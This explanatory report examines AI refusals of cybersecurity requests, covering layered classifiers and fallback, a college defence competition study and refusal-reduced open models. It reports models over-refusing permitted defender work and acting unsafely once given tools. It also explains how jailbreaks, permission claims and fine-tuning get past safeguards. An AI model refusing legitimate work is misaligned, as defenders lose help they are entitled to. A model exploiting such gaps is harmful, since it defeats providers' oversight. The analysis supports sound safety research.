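# How safety training, system policies and deployment settings affect refusals in AI models with hacking skills

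## What decides whether a model helps with a cyber request

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can find flaws in software (vulnerabilities) and write code that takes advantage of them (exploits). This skill is recent and has grown fast. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), the company's models solved 27% of a set of capture-the-flag challenges (hacking puzzles solved by finding a hidden string of text) in August 2025 and 76% three months later. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) placed GPT-6 Astra at "Critical", the top level of the company's risk scale for hacking. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working exploits for them without human guidance.

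Companies that run AI models with hacking skills want defenders, but not intruders, to be able to use those skills. They cannot tell the two apart by the subject of a request, because attack and defence draw on the same knowledge. Work that serves both sides is called dual use. Suppose a hospital technician reads that the hospital's file-transfer software has a known flaw. She asks a model whether the flaw is exploitable on the hospital's version, and asks for a short program to prove it. She can use this program, called a proof of concept, to decide whether to patch tonight or next month. An intruder would want the same program and could ask for it in the same words.

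*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) grades a series of requests that begin the same way. Scanning a private codebase for common vulnerabilities gives an attacker little. Scanning it and writing exploits for the vulnerabilities found does the main technical work of an attack. If the model is also told to find exposed machines on the internet and run the exploits against them, it carries out most of the attack itself. The technician's request is of the second kind. Her stated purpose is weak evidence either way. The same researchers found that three leading models refused a request to copy password files out of cloud storage and erase the logs, but complied when the same request had a different opening.

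### From the message to the answer

The provider, or the firm that built the product the technician is using, adds a system prompt before her message. This is a set of standing instructions that the user usually does not see. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety document for a family of three models named Sol, Terra and Luna, describes one use of it. OpenAI puts its rules on when a model must ask before taking a risky action in the system prompt, where the company can change them quickly and developers can adapt them. Such rules work only to the extent that training has taught the model to follow them.

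The request next goes to an input classifier, a small automated system that judges whether a request is harmful. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, a help page for its Claude Fable models, explains that the checks cover every request and everything else the model reads, including files, memory and search results. The technician could therefore trigger the classifier by attaching a vulnerability report, even if the typed message contained nothing suspicious.

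If the request gets through, the model answers in full, answers in part or declines. Another classifier checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway. OpenAI also monitors accounts and sends those that pass certain risk thresholds to deeper automated review and sometimes to a human reviewer. The company may then tighten the filters for that account, ask the user to apply for verified access, or ban the user. The account's record can also change how the model behaves. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a second, stricter refusal boundary, also trained into the model, which OpenAI switches on for accounts it rates as higher risk. This boundary rules out most of the dual-use work that the standard policy allows.

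Users can't easily tell these layers apart, and company documents blur them too, as when OpenAI writes of "classifier-based refusals". It helps to use separate terms. A refusal comes from the model because of its training. A block comes from a filter outside the model, regardless of what the model would have done. A fallback sends a request caught by the filter to a weaker model.

### How refusals get into a model

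Developers first write a policy, then train the model to follow it. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this for GPT-5. The training builds on deliberative alignment, an earlier OpenAI method, and has two stages.

The first stage trains the model on example answers. OpenAI attaches the relevant part of the policy to a prompt and has a reasoning model, called the teacher, reason through the case and answer. A second model, also given the policy, filters out unsafe answers. OpenAI then removes the policy text from the prompt and trains the new model to produce the same reasoning and answer, so that it learns to apply the policy without being shown it. In experiments on this method, *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) found that larger teacher models showed stronger safety behaviour on the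 training data.

The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes its own answers, automated graders score them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. OpenAI rewarded its older models for correctly refusing or complying, which made the decision depend on the prompt's apparent intent. Yuan and colleagues show the effect in o3, a model from that era. It gave the electrical details of setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance when the question read like an engineering exercise, but refused when asked for the same facts in slightly blunter wording.

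The newer reward grades the answer instead. One grader scores safety, s, and another scores helpfulness, h, each from 0 to 1, and the reward is h × s. Suppose the technician makes her request under an imaginary policy that bars working exploits. With invented scores, a complete exploit would get 1.0 × 0 = 0, however useful she found it. A curt "I can't help with that" would get perhaps 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. An explanation of the flaw, with directions for checking her version and patching it, might get 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. Adding half-finished exploit code to that explanation could raise helpfulness to 0.9 but cut safety to 0.5, for a reward of 0.45. Training therefore pushes the model towards the most useful answer that stays within the policy. OpenAI teaches three kinds of response: a direct answer, a high-level answer without operational detail, and a refusal that points to alternatives.

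To test the change, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of one model that differed only in the style of safety training, and ran them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic. The version trained with the newer reward was safer on dual-use prompts and about as safe on malicious ones. However, OpenAI used its own models to grade the responses against its own policy. Sorting prompts by intent was also unreliable, and the researchers give "exploit this buffer overflow" as an example of a prompt whose intent is a matter of opinion.

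Safety training gives models an uneven tendency to refuse. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) compared models' answers to the same task under benign, dual-use and malicious framings. Some models looked safe on average yet switched between helping and declining after a minor paraphrase, which a single refusal rate would not show.

### Filters and fallback

Running a second large model over every conversation would be slow and expensive, so providers arrange filters in stages. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system in which a linear probe, a cheap calculation on the model's internal activity, checks every exchange, and larger classifiers check only those it flags. OpenAI uses a similar arrangement for GPT-5.6. A fast classifier first checks whether a message concerns biology or cybersecurity. If it does, a specially trained reasoning model sorts the answer into a threat category and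 blocks it if the risk is high. For Sol and Terra, OpenAI added classifiers on the model's internal activity that can pause an answer mid-sentence while another check determines whether it can continue.

OpenAI makes its filters stricter than its models' training, so they block some dual-use help that the models would give, such as using agents (models that use tools over many steps) to search for vulnerabilities at scale, or chaining exploits together. The company can then relax the filters for users it trusts.

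Anthropic's Fable models rely heavily on fallback. When a classifier flags a request for offensive cyber techniques, the system reruns it on an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and tells the user. Developers who use Fable through the API must set up this fallback themselves, or flagged requests simply stop. The system blocks attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning, with no fallback. This design assumes that the danger lies mainly in the stronger model's extra skill, which the filter restricts. If Opus 4.8 can write the technician's proof of concept, letting it do so adds little risk.

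### The same model in different hands

Verified access loosens the filters for people whose identity and purpose the provider has checked. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes Daybreak, a programme whose basic tier removes the system-level cyber filters from GPT-5.6 Sol. In return, users accept identity checks, monitoring, limits on approved use and legal attestations. Individual users also need hardware security keys, because a verified account is worth stealing. Once the hospital technician passes the checks, she has a good chance of getting her program.

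A closed environment, meaning a computer system without access to outside networks, limits what an exploit, or a model that oversteps its instructions, can reach. OpenAI advises Daybreak customers to run security work in one and to test its boundaries regularly. Isolation doesn't necessarily change how likely the model is to write an exploit. It also offers very little protection against malicious users, because they choose where to run the code.

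Nearly all the controls described so far don't apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download. The person running the model writes the system prompt, and no provider screens the exchange with a classifier, falls back to a weaker model or reviews the user's account. Only the trained refusals remain, and the user can weaken those with further training.

### Refusals and danger can part

A model's refusal rate is not enough to judge its remaining misuse potential, which is the harm a person with bad intent could still do with the model as deployed, so the two need separate measurement. On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get a model past its safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. But Astra was also a much better hacker. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, gave both models 226 challenges in finding and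 exploiting flaws in real software and hardware, and Astra solved 86 while Sol solved 34. Astra therefore helps with a smaller share of harmful requests, but its help is more useful to an attacker.

How much a jailbreak helps an attacker depends on whether it reduces the model's skill. In one OpenAI experiment, it barely did. With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.6% of the tasks in CyberGym, a security benchmark, without a jailbreak and 83.0% with the best general-purpose jailbreak found by OpenAI's automated search. With blocking on, that jailbreak succeeded on 10% of tasks at first and on none after fixes. The last result covers only that jailbreak, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, expected more testing to find others like it.

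A model that refuses almost nothing but cannot write working exploits gives an intruder less help than a search engine would. For this reason, OpenAI did not apply its classifiers on internal activity to Luna, the least capable of the three GPT-5.6 models. Anthropic's fallback depends on the same reasoning.

### Multiplying the layers

For a model with one filter behind it, the arithmetic is short. If the model refuses a share r of requests, and the filter blocks a share b of the rest, then

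completion rate = (1 − r)(1 − b)

Suppose a system receives 1,000 harmful requests in a hypothetical example. The model refuses 600, so its refusal rate r is 0.6. The filter blocks 300 of the remaining 400, so its block rate b is 0.75. The system completes the other 100, or a fraction (1 − 0.6)(1 − 0.75) = 0.10 of all the harmful requests.

The trap is in b. Suppose the filter's builders test it alone on all 1,000 requests and it flags 900. Putting b = 0.9 into the formula gives a completion rate of 4%, less than half the true figure. The filter caught all 600 requests that the model would have refused anyway, and did worse on the 400 that the model let through. Blatant requests are easy for both layers and well-disguised ones are hard for both, so b must come from what the model lets through. (If the filter stands in front of the model, the roles swap: r must then come from what the filter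 lets through.)

OpenAI's published figures suggest that this overlap is large. On a deliberately hard set of cyber examples, the GPT-5.6 monitor caught 74.9% when checking prompts and 79.8% when checking answers. If the two checks had failed independently, together they would have caught about 95%, but the overall figure was 80.6%. If "overall" means that either check caught the example, which is the natural reading, then checking prompts added almost nothing to checking answers. For biology, OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from the classifiers to make their mistakes less alike.

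The value of b also depends on the set of requests. Lifting the filters for verified defenders raised GPT-5.6 Sol's completion rate from 5% to 90% on proof-of-concept requests, but only from 1.5% to 2.0% on a set of more aggressive requests, nearly all of which the model itself refused.

An attacker's chance of success also differs from the completion rate, because attackers can ask again. If each try has a 10% chance of success, twenty independent tries have about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of at least one success. Long tasks have the opposite effect. OpenAI argues that serious cyber misuse takes dozens to hundreds of turns, and that an attacker who needs a new trick at each turn will soon get stuck, since even a 98% chance of passing each of 50 checks gives only a 36% chance of passing them all. This argument fails if one jailbreak works at every turn, so OpenAI concentrates its testing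 on jailbreaks of that kind.

### The measures

| Measure | What it counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | Requests that the model itself declines | All requests that reach the model |
| Completion rate | Requests that the model answers, with no refusal or block | All requests in the set |
| Over-refusal | Legitimate requests that meet a refusal or a block | All legitimate requests |
| Classifier recall | Harmful items that the classifier flags | All harmful items in the test |
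| Task success, safeguards on | Tasks that the model finishes inside the deployed system | All tasks attempted |
| Task success, safeguards off | The same tasks, without the provider's protections | All tasks attempted |

Partial answers are hard to score on the first two. If the technician gets a good explanation but no program, one grader may record a refusal and another a completion, so rates from different tests are rarely comparable.

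Recall has a different weakness, because a classifier that flags everything scores 100%. It should be reported alongside over-refusal, which depends heavily on whose requests are sampled. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an earlier filter system raised the refusal rate by 0.38% on 5,000 random conversations with Claude, but a random sample contains few security questions. If one conversation in 200 concerned exploits and a filter stopped half of those, the overall rate would rise by only a quarter of a percentage point, yet security workers would find the product close to unusable. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models. Anthropic tells Fable users on its help page to expect frequent fallbacks on cyber work. Its billing rules also hint that false alarms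 are more common in cybersecurity than in some other categories, since it charges for requests blocked before any output only in the categories where false alarms are rarest, and cybersecurity is not one of them.

A "safeguards off" result can also understate a model's ability, because switching off the filters leaves the trained refusals in place, and these can look like a lack of skill. OpenAI reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.4, scored 65% on a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting in biology, or 83.8% if its refusals and partial answers counted as correct. The model's real ability lies somewhere between the two figures, and anyone who got past the refusals could use all of it.

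## Refusals of defenders' requests in a college cyber-defence competition

Over-refusal is hard to measure because researchers seldom know who typed a request. The US National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition (NCCDC) avoids this problem because every student on a team is an authorised defender. The teams run a set of live computer systems and protect them while professional hackers attack. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,390 conversations from the competition, in which any refusal went to a defender entitled to assistance. Each conversation consisted of one message and one answer from a language model.

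The researchers, who work at the AI data and testing company Scale AI, chose Claude 3.5 Sonnet to represent "safety-focused" models, GPT-4o to represent general-purpose models and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to represent open-weight models. Overall, the models refused 291 requests, or 12.2%. Claude refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. Llama's low rate is not evidence of good judgement, because the data contain no attackers and a model that answered every request would have had a perfect record.

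The refusal rate varied more by task than by model. It was 43.8% for system hardening (closing off a system's weak points before anyone attacks them), 34.3% for malware analysis, 22.7% for vulnerability assessment, 18.9% for incident response and zero for log analysis (reading records of what a system has done).

### How an answer came to count as a refusal

Campbell and colleagues counted as refusals answers in which the model declined, answers that sent the student elsewhere ("I'd recommend consulting a professional"), and "degraded assistance", meaning generic advice without usable detail. A program searched each answer for set phrases and counted it as a refusal if it found even one. The phrases included obvious ones such as "I'm unable to", but also "potentially malicious" and "could be used for".

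Those last two phrases also appear in good answers. An answer about malware will often call a file potentially malicious, and one about hardening may tell the student to switch off a service because it could be used for an intrusion. The program would have marked both as refusals, which may be why hardening, about the least aggressive thing a defender does, had the highest refusal rate. This can't fully explain the result, though, because answers about logs also tend to mention potentially malicious traffic, and the program found no refusals there.

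Three of the researchers checked 200 answers by hand and agreed with the program on 80% of them. The program labelled 50% of the sample as refusals, while the researchers labelled 35%. By the researchers' judgement, then, about 35 of every 100 answers the program flagged were not refusals, and about five of every 100 it passed were refusals.

The evidence doesn't quite support Campbell and colleagues' conclusion that their published rates are upper bounds. The program flagged half of the sample but only an eighth of the full data, so the sample was probably balanced between flagged and unflagged answers. If the same error rates held across all 2,390 conversations, correcting the errors would remove about 100 false refusals and add about 100 missed ones. The overall 12.2% could then be roughly right even though a third of the refusal labels were wrong. The comparisons between tasks are less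 reliable, because the misleading phrases are more likely to appear in some tasks than in others.

In a blog post about the study, *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, Campbell (2026) calls the 12.2% "outright refusal" and says the figure rises once degraded answers are included. The paper's 12.2% already includes them.

### Attack words

The researchers listed eleven words that attackers and defenders share, among them "exploit", "payload" and "shell". The models refused 30.5% of prompts containing one of these words and 11.2% of the rest, a ratio of 2.72. The counts in this table are calculated from the paper's percentages.

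| Prompt contains | Refused | Approximate count |
|---|---|---|
| An attack word | 30.5% | 36 of 118 |
| No attack word | 11.2% | 255 of 2,272 |
| A sign of authorisation | 21.8% | 25–30 of 110–150 |
| No sign of authorisation | 11.6% | 260 of 2,250 |
| An attack word and a sign of authorisation | 50.0% | 5 of 10 |
| An attack word only | 28.7% | 31 of 108 |

Campbell and colleagues call attack vocabulary the dominant predictor of refusal. Prompts containing a word such as "payload" were much more likely to be refused, but seven in eight refusals were of prompts that contained none of the eleven attack words. A student who avoided all eleven would therefore still have faced most of the refusals.

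The researchers' follow-up points the same way. They trained simple classifiers to predict from a prompt whether the model would refuse it, and scored them by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen refused prompt above a randomly chosen answered one. Random guessing scores 0.5. A classifier given only whether the prompt contained attack words or signs of authorisation scored 0.572. One given the prompt's embedding, a list of numbers representing its overall meaning, scored 0.827. Refused prompts also clustered together. Among the ten nearest neighbours of a refused prompt, 32.7% were also refused, compared with 12.3% for other prompts. The models were evidently reacting to a prompt's overall meaning rather than checking it for banned words.

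*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) offers one explanation of how such a region might form, based on experiments on small models. The researchers removed the openly harmful words from harmful examples of the sort used in safety training, and called the remaining phrasing "refusal triggers". In the models' internal activity, harmless questions that the models refused were closer to these triggers than harmless questions that they answered. On this account, a model trained to refuse "write a script that scans the network and steals passwords" also becomes more likely to refuse requests for scripts that only scan networks.

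A simpler explanation also fits the students' data, which is that the model refused requests because of what they asked for. An embedding captures a request's content as well as its wording, and some students asked for fairly aggressive things, such as a tool that would try default passwords on every web application on a network. A model that declined such requests purely on their content would produce the same clusters and the same 0.827. Campbell and colleagues did not match the prompts with and without attack words by task, although they describe them as "semantically equivalent". The students wrote the prompts for whatever job was at hand.

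### Saying that one has permission

Requests in which students said they were on the defending team and that the exercise was official were refused more often than requests without this context (21.8% against 11.6%). The blog post reports that describing damage already under way seemed to reduce refusals slightly, but gives no figure.

The highest refusal rate in the paper, 50.0%, was for prompts with both an attack word and a sign of authorisation. There were only ten such prompts, and two fewer refusals would have lowered the rate to 30%, about the same as for attack words alone. That is too few prompts to conclude that the two effects multiply.

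The study also counts terms as signs of authorisation when they hardly indicate permission. Its list includes "blue team" (security jargon for the defenders) and "authorized", but also "our network", "pentest" and "competition". "Defender" is on the list too, so a question about Windows Defender, Microsoft's antivirus program, could count as a statement of authority. The researchers prevented "PowerShell", a Windows administration tool, from counting as "shell", but they describe no similar step for "Defender".

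Campbell and colleagues suggest two reasons for the result. A justification may confirm to the model that the request is sensitive. Or the model may have learned that people who say "I'm a security researcher" are often trying to manipulate it, since that line is common in jailbreaks.

Users' explanations may accompany refusals without causing them, because people may explain themselves more when they make riskier requests, which are also more likely to be refused. The student who wanted the password tool said it was for a competition try-out, but someone asking how to search a log file has little reason to mention official permission.

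The researchers tried to rule this out by rewriting prompts to remove the signs of authorisation while keeping the technical request. Refusals fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, most of the way to the 11.6% for prompts that never had such signs. This is weaker evidence than it appears because, as they describe it, they rewrote only the *refused* prompts. A model's answers vary from one run to the next, so some of these prompts would have been answered on a second try without any changes, while prompts that succeeded the first time had no chance to fail. The researchers don't report resending the refused prompts unchanged, which would have controlled for this. Their published example doesn't isolate authorisation either. In the password-tool prompt, "cybersecurity competition try-out" became "cybersecurity challenge", and training "our cyber athletes" became enhancing "our skills". Llama answered the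 new version in full, but that version still gives an innocent purpose.

Better-controlled evidence comes from outside security. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open-weight models on 1,000 harmless prompts that sound alarming, with and without an opening such as "I am a defense lawyer". The prompts were otherwise identical, so task difficulty cannot explain any difference in refusals. With the opening, refusals rose sharply in Llama 3.1, Gemma 4 and Apertus, while Qwen 3 hardly refused anything either way. Refusals also rose when Llama was asked to extract information from real paragraphs of Swiss court judgments in English. It refused 18.8% of them without an opening and 69.0% when the user claimed to work for a national supreme court.

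This makes a real effect in the students' data more plausible, but it counts against the idea that the models were detecting manipulation. Kucherenko and colleagues also tried an opening from a standard type of jailbreak, and Gemma and Apertus refused less with it than with the polite legal openings. A model that was detecting manipulation should refuse more with the jailbreak opening. It seems more likely that mentioning courts and criminal defence makes a harmless prompt resemble a sensitive one, in line with Campbell and colleagues' first suggestion. Small models may also just be bad at detecting manipulation.

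In biology, *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested a system prompt that described the user as a credentialed researcher doing approved work. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 61.7% of harmless protein-design requests under this prompt, up from 41.7% under a neutral one. Mistral Large 3 and Amazon Nova Pro refused none. The Claude figures rest on twelve prompts run five times each, and their confidence intervals overlap slightly, although the researchers call them separate from those of two other conditions. Most of Claude's refusals in the test were blocks by Anthropic's filter. If the rise is real, it may come from a filter as easily as from trained behaviour, and it is specific to particular systems rather than common to language models in general.

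### What a stated purpose is worth

Models should not simply believe what users tell them, because an attacker can easily lie about their purpose. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (Jones, Dziemian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who claims to be a Wikipedia security engineer and asks for a test of the site's login page. The model has no reliable way to check the claim.

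Attackers already rely on claiming to have permission. On August 4, 2026, the security research group Cisco Talos published an analysis of prompt logs recovered from attackers' computers. According to *AI Guardrails Don't Need to Be Hacked, Just Asked Nicely*, a blog post by Convective, a company that builds AI systems for businesses, Talos found no sophisticated trickery, and most of the time the attacker said something like "I'm allowed to do this" and the model complied.

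This finding is compatible with the college result, though the two appear to be opposites. The models in the competition still answered about 78% of the prompts that carried a sign of authorisation. An attacker can also try again after a refusal, and the quoted finding doesn't include a count of failed attempts.

A claim of permission should make a model more suspicious if attackers make such claims more often than honest users do, and less suspicious if they make them less often. About one in twenty of the students' prompts contained a sign of authorisation. This example assumes that honest users claim permission at that rate and uses invented figures for attackers, who send 1% of all requests and claim permission in half of them. Out of 10,000 requests, 100 come from attackers, 50 of them with a claim, and 9,900 come from honest users, 495 of them with a claim. A request with a claim then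 has a 9% chance (50 out of 545) of coming from an attacker, up from 1% for requests overall. Some extra caution would be rational, but a model that refused every request with a claim would refuse about ten from defenders for each one from an attacker, and attackers could avoid these refusals by leaving the claim out.

Campbell and colleagues want developers to train models to analyse intent instead of reacting to surface similarity. It is hard to see how a model could do this from one message. An attacker who typed the students' 2,390 prompts word for word would have got the same answers to 88% of them. A thief making the cloud-storage request that Linder and colleagues tested could hide their intent just by leaving out the malicious preamble.

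A stronger proposal in Campbell's blog post is to have the system around the model signal authorisation, so that a user can't forge it by typing. That only helps if models act on the signal. In *SudoBench*, Siu, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on office tasks such as sending a client's contact list to a colleague. The surrounding software, not the user, specified which actions the session allowed and whether it had verified a document's author. The models then refused most of the unauthorised requests, but still failed to carry out 37% of the authorised ones. The reason they gave most often was that the material was sensitive, even though the action was authorised. These weren't security tasks, and some of the failures weren't refusals (a model could run out of turns, for instance).

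### What working defenders report

The competition lasts a few days and its players are students, but professional network defenders describe similar trouble, mostly without numbers. In a post of August 25, 2026, Cisco Talos used the term "safety penalty" for the time an analyst loses when a model refuses to unscramble a piece of malware or explain a working exploit, and somebody has to do the job by hand during an incident. According to the post, attackers avoid this delay because they can pick a model that doesn't refuse.

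Talos advises security teams to have a fallback that they control. For example, a team might run an open-weight model on its own machines and have a gateway pass it whatever the main model refuses. Talos also tells teams to measure their own refusal rates, which is sensible, since it gives none. Its evidence is a single incident, in which responders at the AI hosting company Hugging Face met a refusal while investigating a break-in. The claim about attackers also needs qualifying, because logs that Talos had published three weeks earlier show that some attackers do use models with safeguards and talk their way past them.

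Other reports are anecdotal. TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (2026) quotes Valentina Palmiotti, a researcher at IBM X-Force, who found that Anthropic's newly released Fable model rejected even "innocuous tasks like reading a blog post". Her complaint is about a filter blocking requests, not about trained refusals. The article also quotes the argument, in Anthropic's defence, that it is better to catch too many people at launch and relax the rules later.

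In InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, practitioners complain instead that the same request can get a full answer one day and a refusal another, even after the provider has verified the user. The refusals matter, according to Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security firm NCC Group, because it is almost impossible to confirm that a flaw is dangerous without trying to reproduce it. The flaw may be unreachable in practice or depend on a rare configuration.

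This evidence doesn't give a refusal rate, because people complain about the requests that fail and don't mention the ones that work. The college study's methods section describes comparing each team's refusal rate with its competition score, which might have shown whether refusals hurt the defenders' performance, but the paper reports no result.

### Newer models

All three models in the college study date from 2024, and developers have since changed how they train refusals. OpenAI, for example, moved to grading answers instead of prompts. The students may also be unusual, because beginners probably phrase requests more bluntly than professionals do. For some members of the team that won the competition's 20th championship, the season was their first experience of cybersecurity, according to the team captain quoted in UTSA's *University of California, Irvine wins Alamo Cup*.

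Later models were tested on different requests, so their refusal rates can't be compared with the 12.2% to show a trend. The tests do show that surface cues still affect whether models refuse. Jones and colleagues set up practice servers with deliberate flaws and made them appear under the addresses of real websites. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every task, citing US computer crime law and the address. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 13%, and the researchers attribute this lower rate to a general willingness to attack rather than to better awareness of its surroundings.

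*CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, November 2026) is the closest thing to an update. Its benchmark has 430 pieces of vulnerable software. For each one, a model has to explain a flaw, then write a proof of concept, then a full exploit. Security experts rated every proof of concept by how much work it would leave an attacker to do. The researchers counted explanations and low-rated proofs of concept as safe, and everything else as risky.

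Unlike the college study, this design can show whether a model helps too much. Five of the seven closed models refused every risky request, but they also refused between 28% and 62% of the safe ones. The other two helped with some risky requests and were poor at telling low-risk proofs of concept from high-risk ones. Some of the over-refusal is debatable, since pairs of experts disagreed about whether a request was safe or risky about one time in six. The safe requests also included working demonstrations of known flaws, which is more than most of the students seem to have asked for. Even so, disputed cases alone probably don't explain why the five models refused at least 28% of safe requests.

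The three open-weight models in the same test rarely refused requests. They succeeded on 59% to 64% of the risky requests whose results the researchers could check automatically, so an attacker refused by the closed models could use an open-weight one instead.

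## Open models compared with copies whose refusals were reduced

The three models that Campbell and colleagues compared differ in far more than their safety training, so many things could explain the gaps between them. Open-weight models allow a closer comparison because outside developers publish altered copies that refuse less, and researchers can give the official model and the copy the same work. David and Gervais (2026) did this in *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents* to find out whether safety training makes a model worse at legitimate security work when it acts as an agent.

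They tested four pairs. Two of the official models were Google's Gemma 4 31B and Gemma 4 26B ("31B" means 31 billion parameters, the adjustable values inside a model). The other two, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder 7B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, were smaller and older.

### Thirty tasks and an automatic check

The agents worked in a closed environment on small programs with known flaws. The 30 tasks fell into five classes:

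- finding a flaw and naming the place in the code where it lies
- working out whether the flawed code can be reached at all
- proving the flaw by setting it off (proof of trigger)
- verifying a patch
- writing a report on the flaw

A program graded each run by checking the agent's final output against fixed conditions. In one task, the code joined pieces of text into a file path without checking them, a flaw that can let a user open files outside the intended folder. The official Gemma 31B opened the right file and wrote a plausible report, but it named read_user_file as the flawed function instead of open_user_file, so the run failed. The copy with reduced refusals named the right function and passed.

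Each run also got a "grounding" score from zero to five, with one point each for reading the right file, naming it, naming the right function, naming the type of flaw and citing evidence from the code. This gave partial credit to runs that failed.

Every model tried each task five times, for 150 runs. David and Gervais also ran the official 31B with other prompts, which brought the security runs to 1,500. Another 800 runs on non-security tasks served as controls.

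### Results by pair

| Model | Official: successes | Copy: successes | Official: grounding | Copy: grounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1 of 150 (0.7%) | 21 of 150 (14.0%) | 3.27 | 3.91 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0 of 150 (0.0%) | 16 of 150 (10.7%) | 1.64 | 4.12 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 8 of 150 (5.3%) | 3 of 150 (2.0%) | 3.17 | 3.21 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 of 150 (3.3%) | 0 of 150 (0.0%) | 2.80 | 0.21 |

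Both Gemma copies did better than the official models. The Qwen copy did slightly worse, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The Llama copy could barely use the tools. Tool failures ended 124 of its 150 runs, compared with 35 for the official model. No model in any pair solved a proof-of-trigger or patch-verification task.

Five attempts at the same task are not independent, so counting every run as separate evidence overstates the evidence for the Gemma gaps. When David and Gervais compared the models task by task, the probability of a gap this large arising by chance was 0.024 for the 31B pair and 0.032 for the 26B pair. The second figure is almost exactly what this test gives when one model does better on six tasks and the other on none (2 ÷ 2⁶ ≈ 0.031). The 26B copy's 16 successes therefore probably came from about six of the 30 tasks. The difference is likely to be real,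 but the evidence comes from only a handful of small programs.

### Failing without refusing

Refusals do not explain the gap between the official 31B Gemma model and its copy with reduced refusals. David and Gervais found no full or partial refusals in those runs, and no "suppressed actions", their label for steps that a model holds back without openly declining. Two AI reviewers, who did not know which model had produced which run, agreed with each other on every refusal judgement in a sample of 120 Gemma runs. Their judgements of why runs failed were much less reliable, matching the study's own labels only 37% and 47% of the time.

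Both 31B models opened the relevant files, but the copy with reduced refusals then named the right function or other code element in 81% of runs, compared with 41% for the official model.

The official model's safety training does work. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemma 4 31B refused 94.5% of plainly harmful requests in chat and 67.3% when it had tools and instructions to act. Finding a bug in a small local program evidently did not trigger this training.

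A success rate near zero can result from refusals, filters or failed attempts. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) ran agents on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles. Claude Fable 5 scored 0% because the model refused or a filter blocked it in all 117 runs. It did have security skills, since it earned 88.4% of the points on a defensive test of investigating recorded attacks. The official Gemma 31B also scored close to zero, but it attempted the puzzles every time. Similarly, in tests by Jones and colleagues, Nvidia's Nemotron Super 120B refused only 3% of the tasks in the simplest setting but was still almost useless. They attributed this to malformed tool calls and runs that stopped too early.

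Unsafe action is a third outcome, separate from refusal and failure. David and Gervais counted an action as unsafe if it broke the rules of the closed environment. The Llama copy completed no tasks but acted unsafely in 3.3% of its runs. The 26B Gemma copy did so in 5.3% of its runs, while the official 26B model never did. The 31B copy, which had the most successes, had no unsafe actions.

A low rate of unsafe actions can be misleading when a model rarely acts. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five open-weight models harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, with and without tools. Command R 7B had the lowest rate of unsafe tool calls, about 11%, but it called a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe.

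A model that refuses a harmful request in chat may still act on it when it has tools. Gupta and colleagues found that 10% to 52% of the harmful requests a model had refused in chat, depending on the model, led to an unsafe tool call in the version with tools. They also changed the wording of the requests when they added tools, so their figures combine the effects of both changes. Rodríguez and colleagues kept each request the same and changed only the instructions and tools around it. Making the tools visible was enough to lower refusals in all eight models they tested, even when the models were instructed to answer in words.

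### Ordinary coding as a control

Safety training could still explain the Gemma gap without any refusals if, for example, it taught the official models to be vague about flaws. David and Gervais set four conditions for concluding that safety training caused such a gap. The copy had to succeed more often, and the official model had to refuse more or leave out more of the security work. The official model's losses had to come at steps specific to security, rather than in general planning or tool use. The copy also could not have a similar lead on ordinary coding.

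The Gemma pairs failed the last condition.

| Tasks | Official 31B | 31B copy | Official 26B | 26B copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 1 of 150 | 21 of 150 | 0 of 150 | 16 of 150 |
| Sanity checks | 0 of 60 | 24 of 60 | 0 of 60 | 31 of 60 |
| Standard coding | 0 of 40 | 15 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 10 of 40 |

The copies outscored the original models by more on the controls, which were routine programming tasks, than on the security tasks. Since the gap appears just as clearly in routine programming, it is unlikely to come from caution about hacking. The larger gap on the controls doesn't show that safety training hurts ordinary coding more, because two of the five security classes were too hard for all the models to show a difference.

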